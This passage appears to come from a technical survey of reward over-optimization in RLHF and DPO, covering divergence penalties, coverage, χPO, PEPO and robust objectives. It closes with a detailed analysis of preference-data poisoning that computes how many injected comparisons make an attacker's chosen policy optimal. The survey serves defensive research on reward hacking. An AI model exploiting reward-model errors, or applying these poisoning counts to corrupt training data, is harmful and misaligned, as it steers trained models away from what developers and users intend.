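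D_α(π ‖ μ) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ π(y) [π(y)/μ(y)]^(α−1).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π/μ, while the Rényi divergence averages a power of that ratio, so a huge increase in the probability of a rare response counts for much more in the Rényi divergence. The table shows both divergences for the 1/t² tail. In each row, the average reward rises by at least 10.

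| Rewards above | Probability under μ | Probability under π | KL (nats) | Rényi, α = 3 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.9 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00015 | 10.4 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000002 | 13.8 |

As the threshold rises, the KL penalty approaches zero but the Rényi penalty grows. Under a Rényi constraint, the best policy also raises a response's probability as a power of its reward instead of exponentially, and it usually gives no probability to responses below a certain reward.

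The theorem of Zhang and colleagues limits how much any policy within a given Rényi divergence of μ can increase the average learned reward. It assumes that the probability of a reward above t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some θ > 0. This includes many heavy tails but excludes power laws such as 1/t². For a power law, such a limit exists only if the average of r^(α/(α−1)) under μ is finite, where α is the order of the divergence. With the 1/t² tail, this average is finite when α = 3 but not when α = 2. A developer who does not know the tail therefore cannot be sure which order is high enough.

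The ceiling applies to the learned reward and does not guarantee any gain in V. A Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, so an equal limit rules out more changes, including useful ones.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a learned reward whose tail they had made heavier by raising scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. A larger reward model, not used in training, supplied the gold score. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from μ. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and leveled off. All runs used a penalty strength β of 1, so the Rényi penalties were also stronger. Some of their advantage may come from holding the policy closer to μ, which a KL penalty with a larger β would also have done.

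### When the reward carries too little information

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward a learned reward must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. Their agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected learned reward, with no penalty. They compare it with an uninformed policy, such as an untrained network, which is useless but mostly harmless. An agent that competently pursues an unrelated goal can do far worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between these two levels.

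Under their first theorem, staying above the safety threshold requires the learned reward to carry at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. Each outcome has some chance of being brought about by the agent if it tried, averaged over possible environments, and p is the largest of these averages. D measures how much the safety threshold differs from the value of pursuing an unrelated goal. If the threshold is 0.5 and the other value, with an allowance for its variability, is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is at most one in a million, the learned reward then needs at least 2.3 million bits, and each comparison label supplies at most one.

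The theorem assumes that each outcome's true reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, so knowing that one outcome is bad gives no information about a similar one. Real reward models are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, but the groups must still be independent. The true reward must also be independent of what the agent can achieve.

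The bound is much weaker for a chatbot answering a single prompt. The model can write any response, so p is 1 and 2.3 bits are enough in principle to identify a safe one. The numbers are large when the designer must prepare for many situations without generalizing between them, as with an agent that acts over long periods in an unfamiliar environment.

Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law, adds a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies. However little information the designer can convey, some combination of learned reward and penalty strength does better on average than those policies, provided only that they sometimes differ in true value. Covariance again explains the result, because if V and r are positively correlated under the starting policy, a small enough push toward r must raise V. But the theorem only proves that such a combination exists.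 It does not show whether a particular reward model will help, how large the benefit is, or which β to use.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a more practical rule. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. A policy trained on M comparisons and limited to K nats of KL divergence can then gain at most

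σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is now the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. With p = 1 and 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 9.9, so moving beyond about 10 nats cannot raise the ceiling of 4.5σ. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats and raise the ceiling to 4.9σ. The general form of this law fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. Because the theory assumes normal true rewards, it doesn't say how far a policy can safely move when true utility has a heavy tail.

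Both theories treat the reward model as fixed before the policy is trained. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating it as the agent acts and people respond. The curves of Gao and colleagues give a rough estimate of the benefit. If developers divide training into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k, assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances covered in each stage add up. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so the first few retrainings help most.

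## Responses the comparison data do not cover

A reward model can be accurate on nearly everything the reference policy μ writes and badly wrong about the rest. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons drawn from μ contains 20,000 responses. If μ writes a certain response once in a million attempts, there is a 2% chance that the dataset includes it. When the dataset doesn't include it, the reward model extrapolates its score from other responses. If that score is too high, training can make the response common even though nobody has judged it.

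### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient measures how well data from μ support conclusions about another policy π. It is the average, under π, of π's probability for a response divided by μ's:

κ(π) = Σ π(y) · π(y)/μ(y).

The coefficient equals 1 when π = μ and grows as π favors responses that are rare under μ. If μ gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the coefficient is 1.1 for a policy that always answers A, 11 for one that always answers B, and 100 for one that always answers C.

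Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a closely related quantity to bound a reward model's error on responses from π. The average error is at most √κ(π) times the root-mean-square error on responses from μ. Suppose a reward model is right about A and B but overrates C by 1. Since C makes up 1% of responses from μ, the root-mean-square error there is 0.1. For a policy that always answers C, the average error is 1, which equals the bound of 0.1 × √100.

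The KL divergence is a weak guard against this. Suppose training raises one response from a probability of 0.000001 to 0.1 and scales down the others equally. The KL divergence is

0.1 log(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.999999) ≈ 1.06 nats,

while the coverage coefficient is about 10,000. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.106. If the reward model overrates that response by 2, the policy gains 0.2 in learned reward, more than enough to pay for the change. Yet the root-mean-square error under μ is only 0.002, so a test on ordinary samples would almost certainly miss it. The coverage coefficient averages the ratio π/μ itself, so its logarithm is the Rényi divergence of order 2, from the family proposed against heavy-tailed errors.

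### Competing with well-covered policies

Theorists often judge a training method by how many comparisons it needs to do nearly as well as some other policy, called the comparator. With a single-policy guarantee, this number depends only on how well the data cover the comparator, whereas an all-policy guarantee makes it depend on the worst-covered policy the learner could have chosen. If the comparator always answers A, the coefficient is 1.1 with a single-policy guarantee and 100 with an all-policy one. For a language model, the worst-covered policy always gives some extremely improbable response, so an all-policy guarantee is almost useless.

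Methods usually achieve a single-policy guarantee through pessimism, which means valuing a policy at the low end of what the data allow. Zhu and colleagues proved such a guarantee for a pessimistic method with linear rewards, and found that ordinary methods depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy. Pessimism can keep a method from relying on unseen responses, but no method can learn from the data that an unseen response is excellent.

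Huang and colleagues construct a case where such a bet goes wrong. In a version with 10,000 comparisons, μ gives an ordinary answer half the time, a bad answer almost half the time, and each of two rare answers 0.005% of the time. The ordinary answer is worth 0.5 and the bad answer is worth 0. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The learner knows all of this except which rare answer is worth 1.

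About one dataset in seven contains neither rare answer, and the reward model may then score the worthless one highest. With β = 0.05, the KL-penalized optimum gives that answer 69% of the time. This policy's average true reward is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for μ and 0.50 for always giving the ordinary answer. The ordinary answer's probability falls from 50% to 31%, even though labelers tend to prefer it to the only alternative in the data. Researchers have seen DPO lower the probability of preferred and rejected responses together, and this example shows one way it can happen.

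Raising β to 0.1 mostly fixes this case. But Huang and colleagues prove that in a harder version no β works well enough. With some fixed probability, DPO's shortfall against a well-covered policy is at least a constant divided by log n, where n is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only halves that bound. They prove the same for a popular variant that adds an imitation term to the DPO loss.

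### χ² preference optimization

Their remedy, χ² preference optimization or χPO, changes one function in DPO. It minimizes

−Σ log σ( β φ[π(y⁺|x)/μ(y⁺|x)] − β φ[π(y⁻|x)/μ(y⁻|x)] ), with φ(z) = z + log z.

DPO uses the link function φ(z) = log z, which converts a probability ratio into an implicit reward. Huang and colleagues also clip the difference between the two implicit rewards to a fixed range.

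The extra z corresponds to a second penalty of β times the χ² divergence, which is (κ(π) − 1)/2. For the response that rises from one in a million to 10%, the divergence is about 5,000. The logarithm is still needed because, with the χ² penalty alone, the optimal policy can give some responses zero probability, and the substitution that lets DPO do without a reward model then fails. Any positive weight on the logarithm, up to 1, gives the same guarantee.

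If all scores lie within an interval of width 1 and β = 0.1, χPO's optimal policy can make no response more than 8.8 times as likely as it was under μ. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is about 22,000. χPO also raises the probability of good responses less. The rewards that raise the probability of C from 1% to 90% under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 raise it only to about 6% under χPO. A developer can lower β to compensate, and Huang and colleagues argue that χPO remains safe at values of β low enough to make DPO fail. In the example with two rare answers, χPO with β = 0.05 gives the ordinary answer 99.9% of the time.

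Their theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that responses come from μ, that true rewards lie between 0 and R, and that the learner can represent the optimal policy. With n comparisons and a suitable β, χPO then falls short of a comparator π by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √( κ(π) log(N/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here N is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and V limits the range of their implicit rewards. Since κ(μ) = 1, the result also implies that with enough data the trained policy is never much worse than the one it started from.

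The proof works because the possible reward error grows with √κ, while the χ² penalty grows with κ. Beyond some point, the penalty for moving to less-covered responses exceeds anything the policy could gain from reward errors there, which a KL penalty does not guarantee.

The bound is more useful for comparing methods than for choosing a dataset size, because e^(2R) is about 22,000 if true rewards span 5 units. The best β also depends on the comparator's coverage, which a developer usually doesn't know. If β is chosen without using the coverage, the bound contains κ instead of √κ.

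Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the table shows how often each method won.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

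At the standard setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. But χPO tolerates long training and a weak penalty, both of which made DPO much worse. Part of this advantage comes from χPO applying a stronger penalty at the same β, and its policies stayed closer to μ. The experiment supports the claim that χPO is easier to tune, but not that it outperforms well-tuned DPO.

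### When Bradley–Terry is false

Reward fitting still produces scores when people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. If each response has its own score and there is no weight penalty, the best-fitting scores make every response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number of wins in the dataset. The fit can still get individual pairings wrong, so the scores depend on how often each pair appears.

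For example, suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If all pairs appear equally often, the three responses get equal scores. If the pairs come from μ, most of C's comparisons are against A, and people usually prefer C to A. C then scores 0.62 above A, and A scores 0.82 above B. The reward model predicts that people prefer C to B 81% of the time, but they prefer B to C 70% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy answers C 84% of the time, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

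Pooling comparisons from people with different values can cause a similar error. Suppose 80% of people rate A above B by 1 point, and 20% rate B above A by 8 points. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 58% of comparisons and its fitted score is 0.34 higher than B's. But B's average reward is 0.8 higher than A's. A comparison gives little information about how strongly someone feels, because a preference of 8 points and one of 80 produce almost the same votes.

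Huang and colleagues ask whether a learner can avoid the Bradley–Terry assumption. When preferences form a cycle, no response is best, so they look for the minimax winner, the policy whose lowest win rate against any other policy is as high as possible. In the cycle above, the minimax winner chooses A, B and C equally often.

Under general preferences, data that cover a minimax winner's responses are not enough to guarantee learning a good policy. Huang and colleagues describe two situations in which a minimax winner gives no response more than twice its probability in the data. Any learner must fail in at least one of them, even if it knows it faces one of the two and however many comparisons it has. In that situation, some opponent beats the learned policy about 53% of the time or more, on average. This can happen because a policy's quality depends on opponents that may be missing from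 the data, whereas under Bradley–Terry it depends only on the rewards of the policy's own responses. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee, but only if the data cover a strong reply to every policy.

### When another model wrote the responses

χPO also assumes that the responses in the dataset come from μ. Many developers instead use public datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a mix of models that includes GPT-4. They can't compute the probabilities those models gave to each response, so they can't measure coverage directly. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, address this with a method called PEPO.

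PEPO splits the comparisons into L parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each, as a small set of adjustments to the same base model. To answer a prompt, PEPO first corrects the policies' probabilities to put them on a common scale. It then gives each response the lowest of its corrected probabilities, which treats disagreement among the policies as a sign of poor coverage, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if three policies give a response corrected probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.02, its value before rescaling is 0.02.

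Sampling exactly from this combined policy requires drawing full responses from one of the policies and rejecting some of them, which takes longer when the policies disagree. In their main experiments, Barla and colleagues therefore used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token.

PEPO has a proven single-policy guarantee that does not require knowing the data distribution or the comparator's coverage. The guarantee limits how far PEPO can fall short of the comparator on the KL-penalized objective. In general, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. When β is large, it can shrink in proportion to 1/(βn), so halving it takes only twice the data. The faster rate depends on the largest ratio between the comparator's probability for a response and the data distribution's, which can be much larger than the average ratio.

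The theorem treats every prompt and response separately, with no generalization between them. Its bound on the squared shortfall grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible responses, so it is too loose to give a useful numerical guarantee for a language model. The theory also requires more policies than Barla and colleagues used. For one prompt with three responses and 95% confidence, it requires 19, but two or three worked best in practice. Huang and colleagues' theorem covers general networks but requires a known data distribution. For Barla and colleagues, the most important open question is how to cover general networks without that requirement.

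In experiments with UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate rose for a few passes over the data and then fell, while PEPO's rose and leveled off. At their best checkpoints, the methods beat the initial model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark at these rates:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

This dataset violates χPO's assumption about where responses come from, and Barla and colleagues found a smaller gap in a synthetic test where the assumption held. PEPO must run several policies for every answer and doesn't produce a single model for further training. Its policies also share a base model, so they may all overrate the same unseen response, which would make their agreement misleading.

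### What ratings add

Even when the data cover the responses being compared, comparisons carry little information about large differences in reward. A response that is better by 5 points wins 99.3% of the time, and one that is better by 8 points wins 99.97% of the time, so telling these gaps apart takes hundreds of comparisons. This is why the bounds above grow exponentially with the range of the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supplements comparisons with a numerical estimate of how much better the preferred response is.

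RDPO adds the rating to the reward in the KL-penalized objective, with a weight that reflects how much the developer trusts the rating. ML-RDPO adds a squared-error term that pulls the gap between two responses' implicit rewards under the policy toward the gap between their ratings. If the rating errors follow a normal distribution with small variance, the bound for ML-RDPO grows only polynomially with the reward range.

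Ratings don't remove the coverage problem, however, because the main bounds for both methods still depend on the worst-covered policy. Viano and colleagues prove single-policy versions with an added χ² term, but found that this term can make RDPO's training numerically unstable. Huang and colleagues successfully trained χPO, which also uses a χ² term, with clipping.

RDPO was the best of the tested methods in three of six comparisons across three models and two benchmarks. ML-RDPO also beat DPO when only half the training pairs had ratings. To test robustness, Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs. RDPO got worse quickly when it relied heavily on the ratings but barely changed when it relied on them less. The preference labels stayed correct throughout, so the test provides little evidence about deliberate corruption of the comparisons.

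### When the error never goes away

More data helps only if the reward model can represent the true reward. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study a learner whose best available reward function is still wrong by up to ζ. The learner chooses a response in each of T rounds and sees a noisy reward for it. Its total shortfall in the KL-penalized objective is at most of order

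(1/β) × [ d log(NT/δ) + Tζ² ],

where N is the number of reward functions it considers and d measures how varied they are. The average loss from the first term shrinks over time, but the second allows a loss of ζ²/β in every round, indefinitely.

The square arises because a policy π falls short of the optimum π\* by β · KL(π ‖ π\*), which for small reward errors is about their variance divided by 2β. Halving the errors therefore cuts this shortfall to a quarter, and halving β doubles it. This result is more reassuring than those for fixed datasets because ζ limits the error on every response, however rare, and a fixed set of comparisons can't establish such a limit. The learner also receives rewards instead of comparisons and must be given ζ, although Hong and colleagues outline a way to search for it. They leave heavy-tailed errors to future work.

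### Correcting the reward itself

Another approach plans for a range of possible true rewards. Wang and colleagues consider every reward whose scores differ from the learned ones by at most δ in total for each prompt. They define this set by limiting the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to become another. They then choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the same reward.

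Suppose responses A, B and C have learned rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ = 0.5. Ordinary robust optimization, which maximizes the worst-case reward, produces a policy that chooses A and B equally often, despite A's higher learned reward. Minimizing worst-case regret instead produces a policy that chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%. As δ shrinks toward zero, this policy always chooses A, and as δ grows, it approaches an equal mix of all three.

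In training, Wang and colleagues approximate this by adding a bonus to the reward of sampled responses that score well but have low probability under the current policy. In their experiments, the gold reward peaked at 1.43 with this method, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, neither of which is pessimistic. Ordinary robust optimization, which applies a different form of pessimism, reached at most 0.79.

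The set of possible rewards treats common and rare responses alike, so for a fixed δ the solution does not depend on μ. A rare response that the reward model overrates by much more than δ still gets most of the probability. The training method partly compensates by increasing δ as the KL divergence from μ grows. But this divergence can be about 1 nat when the coverage coefficient is 10,000, so δ may increase too late to correct for a single rare response.

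Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define the set of possible rewards by reference to μ. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation ρ with the learned one on what the reference policy does. They then choose the policy that does best under the worst reward with that correlation. If the learned reward is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under μ, the true improvement over μ, in standard deviations, is at least

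ρ E_π[r] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(κ(π) − 1 − E_π[r]²).

The second term is a penalty for poor coverage, reduced by the part of the policy change that the learned reward explains. In the earlier example, the rewards move C from 1% to 90% under a KL penalty with β = 0.1. The resulting policy has a coverage coefficient of 81, and the bound is positive only if ρ is above about 0.67. Below that value, some true reward with the assumed correlation makes the policy worse than μ.

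Liu and colleagues compared the method with an earlier one that uses a similar χ² penalty but relies on a single learned reward. Their method had better worst-case returns in all five reinforcement learning environments tested, and its average returns were higher and less variable over a wide range of correlations. A version for rewards that are linear in known features also shows which features the worst-case reward exploits.

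The correlation ρ is hard to estimate precisely enough. Suppose the true reward has variance 1 and the reward model is perfect except that it overrates a one-in-a-million response by 10. The correlation is then 0.99995. For a policy that gives this response 10% of the time, the coverage penalty can reach about 1, which matches the average error. Rounding ρ up to 1 removes the penalty entirely, and a sample of a few thousand responses from μ would probably not reveal the mistake.

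## Adding comparisons to make a chosen policy optimal

Someone who can add comparisons to the dataset can deliberately cause a reward error that makes a particular policy optimal. Nika and colleagues study how many comparisons this takes. They prove theorems about linear rewards and log-linear policies but report no experiments.

### The attacker's problem

The developer starts with a set of clean comparisons, which may be empty. The attacker picks a target policy and adds as few comparisons as possible so that training on the combined dataset produces a policy within ε of the target. The distance between two policies is the sum of the absolute differences in their response probabilities, averaged over prompts. For example, a policy that assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85 to responses A, B and C is 0.1 away from a target that assigns them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90.

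Because the distance between policies is averaged over prompts, ε has to suit the target. If the target differs from the honestly trained policy on only 1% of prompts, the two are at most 0.02 apart, so with ε = 0.02 the attacker succeeds without adding any comparisons. The problem is therefore only meaningful for targets that concern rare prompts if ε is much smaller.

### The count for a single weight

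The simplest case has no clean data and a reward with one weight, ω. An added comparison then matters only through its feature difference z, the feature of the preferred response minus the feature of the other one. The reward-fitting loss is

Σ log(1 + e^(−ωz)) + (λ/2)ω².

At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

λω = Σ z/(1 + e^(ωz)).

The left side is the pull of the weight penalty toward zero, and the right side is the combined pull of the added comparisons. Now multiply both sides by ω and write t = ωz, which is the reward gap that the trained model assigns to the pair:

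λω² = Σ t/(1 + e^t).

The expression t/(1 + e^t) never exceeds 0.2785, a value it reaches at t = 1.28. So n comparisons contribute at most 0.2785n, and the attacker needs

n ≥ λω²/0.2785.

With λ = 1 and ω = 5, that is 90 comparisons. With λ = 0.01, it is one.

A comparison with a tiny feature difference barely changes the weight. With a very large difference, the model soon predicts the label confidently, and the comparison stops changing the weight. The most effective difference is in between, where the trained model predicts the label with 78% confidence. For ω = 5, that difference is about 0.26. An attacker limited to differences of 1 would need 748 comparisons instead of 90, and one limited to differences of 0.1 would need 133.

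This count comes from *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015), which studies how small a training set can be if a teacher who knows the learning algorithm designs every example. For logistic regression with any number of weights, Liu and Zhu proved that the minimum is λ‖ω‖²/0.2785, rounded up. Reward fitting is logistic regression on feature differences, so Nika and colleagues can use the result directly.

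Liu and Zhu construct a teaching set of identical examples that all point in the direction of ω, which would look odd to anyone who inspected it. But their proof of the minimum also allows examples that differ in directions perpendicular to ω, as long as the effects of those differences cancel out. Removing exact duplicates therefore doesn't necessarily raise the number of examples an attacker needs.

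The count also assumes that the developer sums the loss over comparisons. If the developer averages it instead, and there are no clean data, repeating a comparison has no effect, and the attacker can reach a weight ω only if λω² is at most 0.2785. One comparison is still enough to reach ω = 5 when λ = 0.01, but no number of comparisons is enough when λ = 1.

### Without a KL penalty

When β = 0, the best policy gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt, so the attacker's target policy must also choose a single response per prompt. To make the target the unique optimum, the attacker must ensure that it scores higher than every other policy that does this. With 10 prompts and three responses to each, there are 59,048 other policies.

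Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, proved that to confirm the target policy is optimal, it is enough to compare it with its neighbors, the policies that make a different choice in exactly one situation. In the example there are only 20. If any policy did better than the target, some neighbor would too. This is obvious when the model gives one answer and stops, because the prompts don't affect each other. Their result also covers an agent whose choice now affects which situations it meets later. Their attacker could alter the rewards and the behavior of the environment directly, whereas an attacker who adds comparisons can change the rewards only through the fitted weights.

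If the reward is linear, each neighbor gives one linear inequality on ω. Together, these inequalities define a region with flat sides, which Nika and colleagues call a polytope. Every ω inside it makes the target optimal. If the weights fitted to the clean data already lie in this region, the attacker doesn't need to add any comparisons. Otherwise, the attacker looks for the point in the region that takes the fewest comparisons to reach. With no clean data, this is the point closest to zero.

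Suppose the target policy always answers C, each response has its own feature, and the attacker wants C to outscore A and B by at least 1. The smallest weights that do this are 2/3 for C and −1/3 each for A and B, so ‖ω‖² is 2/3. With λ = 1, the attacker needs three comparisons.

The general upper bound that Nika and colleagues give for this case is

m² λSA/(0.2785 s²),

where m is the margin by which the target must win, S is the number of prompts, and A is the number of responses per prompt. The smallest singular value of the matrix of inequalities, s, is low when some combination of the inequalities nearly cancels out. In the example s = 1, and the bound gives 11 comparisons where three are enough.

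Without a KL penalty, only the order of the rewards matters, so the attacker can shrink the margin until one comparison is enough instead of three. In the example, one comparison that prefers C to A raises C's score, lowers A's and leaves B's at zero, which makes "always C" optimal. Liu and Zhu found the same contrast for classifiers, where teaching the exact weights may take many examples but teaching the decision boundary takes one. The factor SA in the bound therefore comes from holding the margin fixed, and doesn't show that larger problems are harder to attack. A wider margin would still help the attacker if the developer stopped training too early to fully separate two nearly equal rewards.

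### With a KL penalty

With β above zero, the target policy must give every response some probability, and the reward that makes it optimal is β times the log of the ratio of its probability to the reference policy's. There are infinitely many competing policies, so a finite list of neighbors no longer helps. Nika and colleagues instead require the KL divergence between the target and the trained policy to be small, which also keeps the two policies' probabilities close.

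If there are no clean data, the count is again λ‖ω‖²/0.2785, where ω now has to produce the required reward. Suppose the reward model and the policy use the same features, and let d be the distance between the target's parameters and those of the reference policy. Then ‖ω‖ = βd, and the attacker needs

λβ²d²/0.2785

comparisons. Doubling β quadruples the count.

Suppose the attacker wants to change the probabilities of responses A, B and C from 90%, 9% and 1% to 5%, 5% and 90%. If each response has its own feature, d² is 28.6. With λ = 1, the attacker needs 2 comparisons at β = 0.1, 26 at β = 0.5, 103 at β = 1 and 411 at β = 2. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, a policy with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85% is close enough, which reduces the number needed at β = 1 from 103 to 87.

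All this requires a reward model that can express the target's log ratios, which it always can if its features are at least as expressive as the policy's. Nika and colleagues require the reverse, that the policy's features be at least as expressive as the reward model's, and under that condition the reward they need may not exist.

### Whether DPO is harder to move

For log-linear policies, DPO is also a logistic regression. Write u for the policy's parameters minus those of the reference policy, and z for the feature difference of a comparison. The loss is

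Σ log(1 + e^(−βu·z)) + (λ/2)‖u‖².

Setting the gradient to zero and multiplying by u gives λ‖u‖² = Σ t/(1 + e^t), with t = βu·z. Each term in the sum is at most about 0.2785, so an attacker starting from scratch needs λd²/0.2785 comparisons. This number doesn't depend on β, because the attacker can make up for a smaller β with larger feature differences. The target above takes 103 comparisons, or 105 if β = 0.1 and no feature difference may exceed 2.

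Nika and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form. Both replace d by d minus a tolerance and round up to an even number. The tolerances differ because the proofs have to convert a small difference between policies into a difference between parameters. For the lower bound, this conversion relies on a constant that they assume is positive, which is true only if the parameters are bounded. Once a policy gives one response nearly 100% of the time, its parameters can change a lot with almost no effect on its behavior.

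From their bounds, Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy. They divide the lower bound for DPO by an upper bound for RLHF, and point out that the numerator grows with d. But the denominator contains ‖ω‖², and when the two methods share features, ‖ω‖ is βd. With no clean data and an exact target, the distance cancels:

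(λd²/0.2785) / (λβ²d²/0.2785) = 1/β².

Before rounding, DPO requires 100 times as many added comparisons as RLHF at β = 0.1, the same number at β = 1, and a quarter as many at β = 2. These ratios don't depend on how far away the target is.

The factor 1/β² arises because λ penalizes the reward weights in RLHF, while in DPO it penalizes the change in the policy's parameters, which is 1/β times as large. The same λ is therefore a much stronger penalty in DPO when β is small. If the developer sets DPO's λ to β² times the λ used for RLHF, the two losses become the same function, and both methods learn the same policy from any dataset, clean or corrupted.

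So the theorem doesn't show that DPO is inherently resistant to added comparisons. The methods may well differ when the reward model and the policy have different features, or when training is inexact, but the theorem doesn't measure those differences.

### How the count grows with clean data

When the dataset starts out empty, only the weight penalty resists the attacker. In a real dataset most of the resistance should come from honest comparisons. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites Nika and colleagues for the finding that misleading RLHF may require a large added set. Their bounds for RLHF do grow with the number of clean comparisons, N. For a model that gives single answers, one of them is

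(λ‖ω‖² + 2N‖ω‖)/0.2785.

But this is an upper bound, so it shows how many added comparisons are enough, and the attacker may need fewer. The upper bound for DPO also grows linearly with N. The only lower bound that accounts for clean data is for DPO, and it equals the number of comparisons needed without any clean data, minus N. It falls as the dataset grows because, in the attacker's best case, the clean comparisons are ones the attacker would have added anyway. If the attacker would need 103 comparisons without clean data, the lower bound drops to zero once the dataset has 103 clean comparisons.

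Linear growth can still be proved for a fixed target by adding up the gradients. Return to a single weight ω, now the reward gap between C and A, so that a comparison between them has a feature difference of 1. Suppose the N clean comparisons are all between C and A, and a share q of them prefer C. At the target weight, the model predicts that people prefer C with probability σ(ω), so the clean comparisons pull ω back with a total strength of N(σ(ω) − q). The added comparisons must balance this as well as the weight penalty. Multiplying by ω as before gives

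n ≥ [λω² + Nω(σ(ω) − q)]/0.2785.

If q is below σ(ω), the clean data contradict the target, and the count grows in proportion to N.

At β = 0.1, the target that puts 90% on C needs a gap of 0.739, which corresponds to a 68% majority for C over A. If only 10% of the clean comparisons prefer C, the attacker must add about 1.53 comparisons for each clean one. The calculation for DPO is the same except that λ(ω/β)² replaces λω². The table compares these minimum counts with the bounds of Nika and colleagues for λ = 1, without tolerances or rounding to even numbers. The DPO count from scratch is 197 rather than 103 because this version has a single feature and leaves out B.

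| Clean comparisons | RLHF: needed | RLHF: upper bound | DPO: needed | DPO: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 197 | 197 |
| 100 | 156 | 533 | 350 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 1,533 | 5,310 | 1,727 | none |
| 10,000 | 15,310 | 53,081 | 15,504 | none |

DPO's apparent advantage stays at about 194 comparisons, so with 10,000 clean comparisons it is only about 1%.

The argument extends to any number of features. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the feature difference in an added comparison has length at most 2, so the comparison contributes a gradient of length at most 2. The number of comparisons the attacker must add is therefore at least half the length of the clean loss's gradient at the target weights. When the clean data come from a fixed source, this gradient grows in proportion to N at any weights other than those that best fit the source.

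The limit on feature differences is essential. For β = 0, Nika and colleagues' upper bound shrinks toward zero as the margin shrinks, even when the clean data strongly contradict the target. The construction behind the bound would then need very large feature differences. Their theorem excludes this case by a condition that, for single answers, requires ‖ω‖ to be at least 0.64.

β has a different effect when clean data contradict the target than when the dataset is empty. Suppose there are 1,000 clean comparisons between C and A, of which 10% prefer C, and λ is negligible. With β = 0, the attacker needs to add 801 ordinary comparisons that prefer C to A, just enough to give C a majority. The table gives the numbers for the usual target with a KL penalty.

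| β | Majority needed for C over A | Ordinary comparisons of C with A | Freely chosen feature differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% | 1,785 | 1,531 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 36,125 | 11,621 |
| 1 | 99.94% | 1,457,900 | 23,869 |

An attacker who can choose feature differences freely avoids most of the disadvantage of a high β. At β = 1, the best comparison uses a feature difference about one-sixth as large as the difference between C and A. The model learns that a response slightly more like C is better, and because the reward is linear, this extends to C itself.

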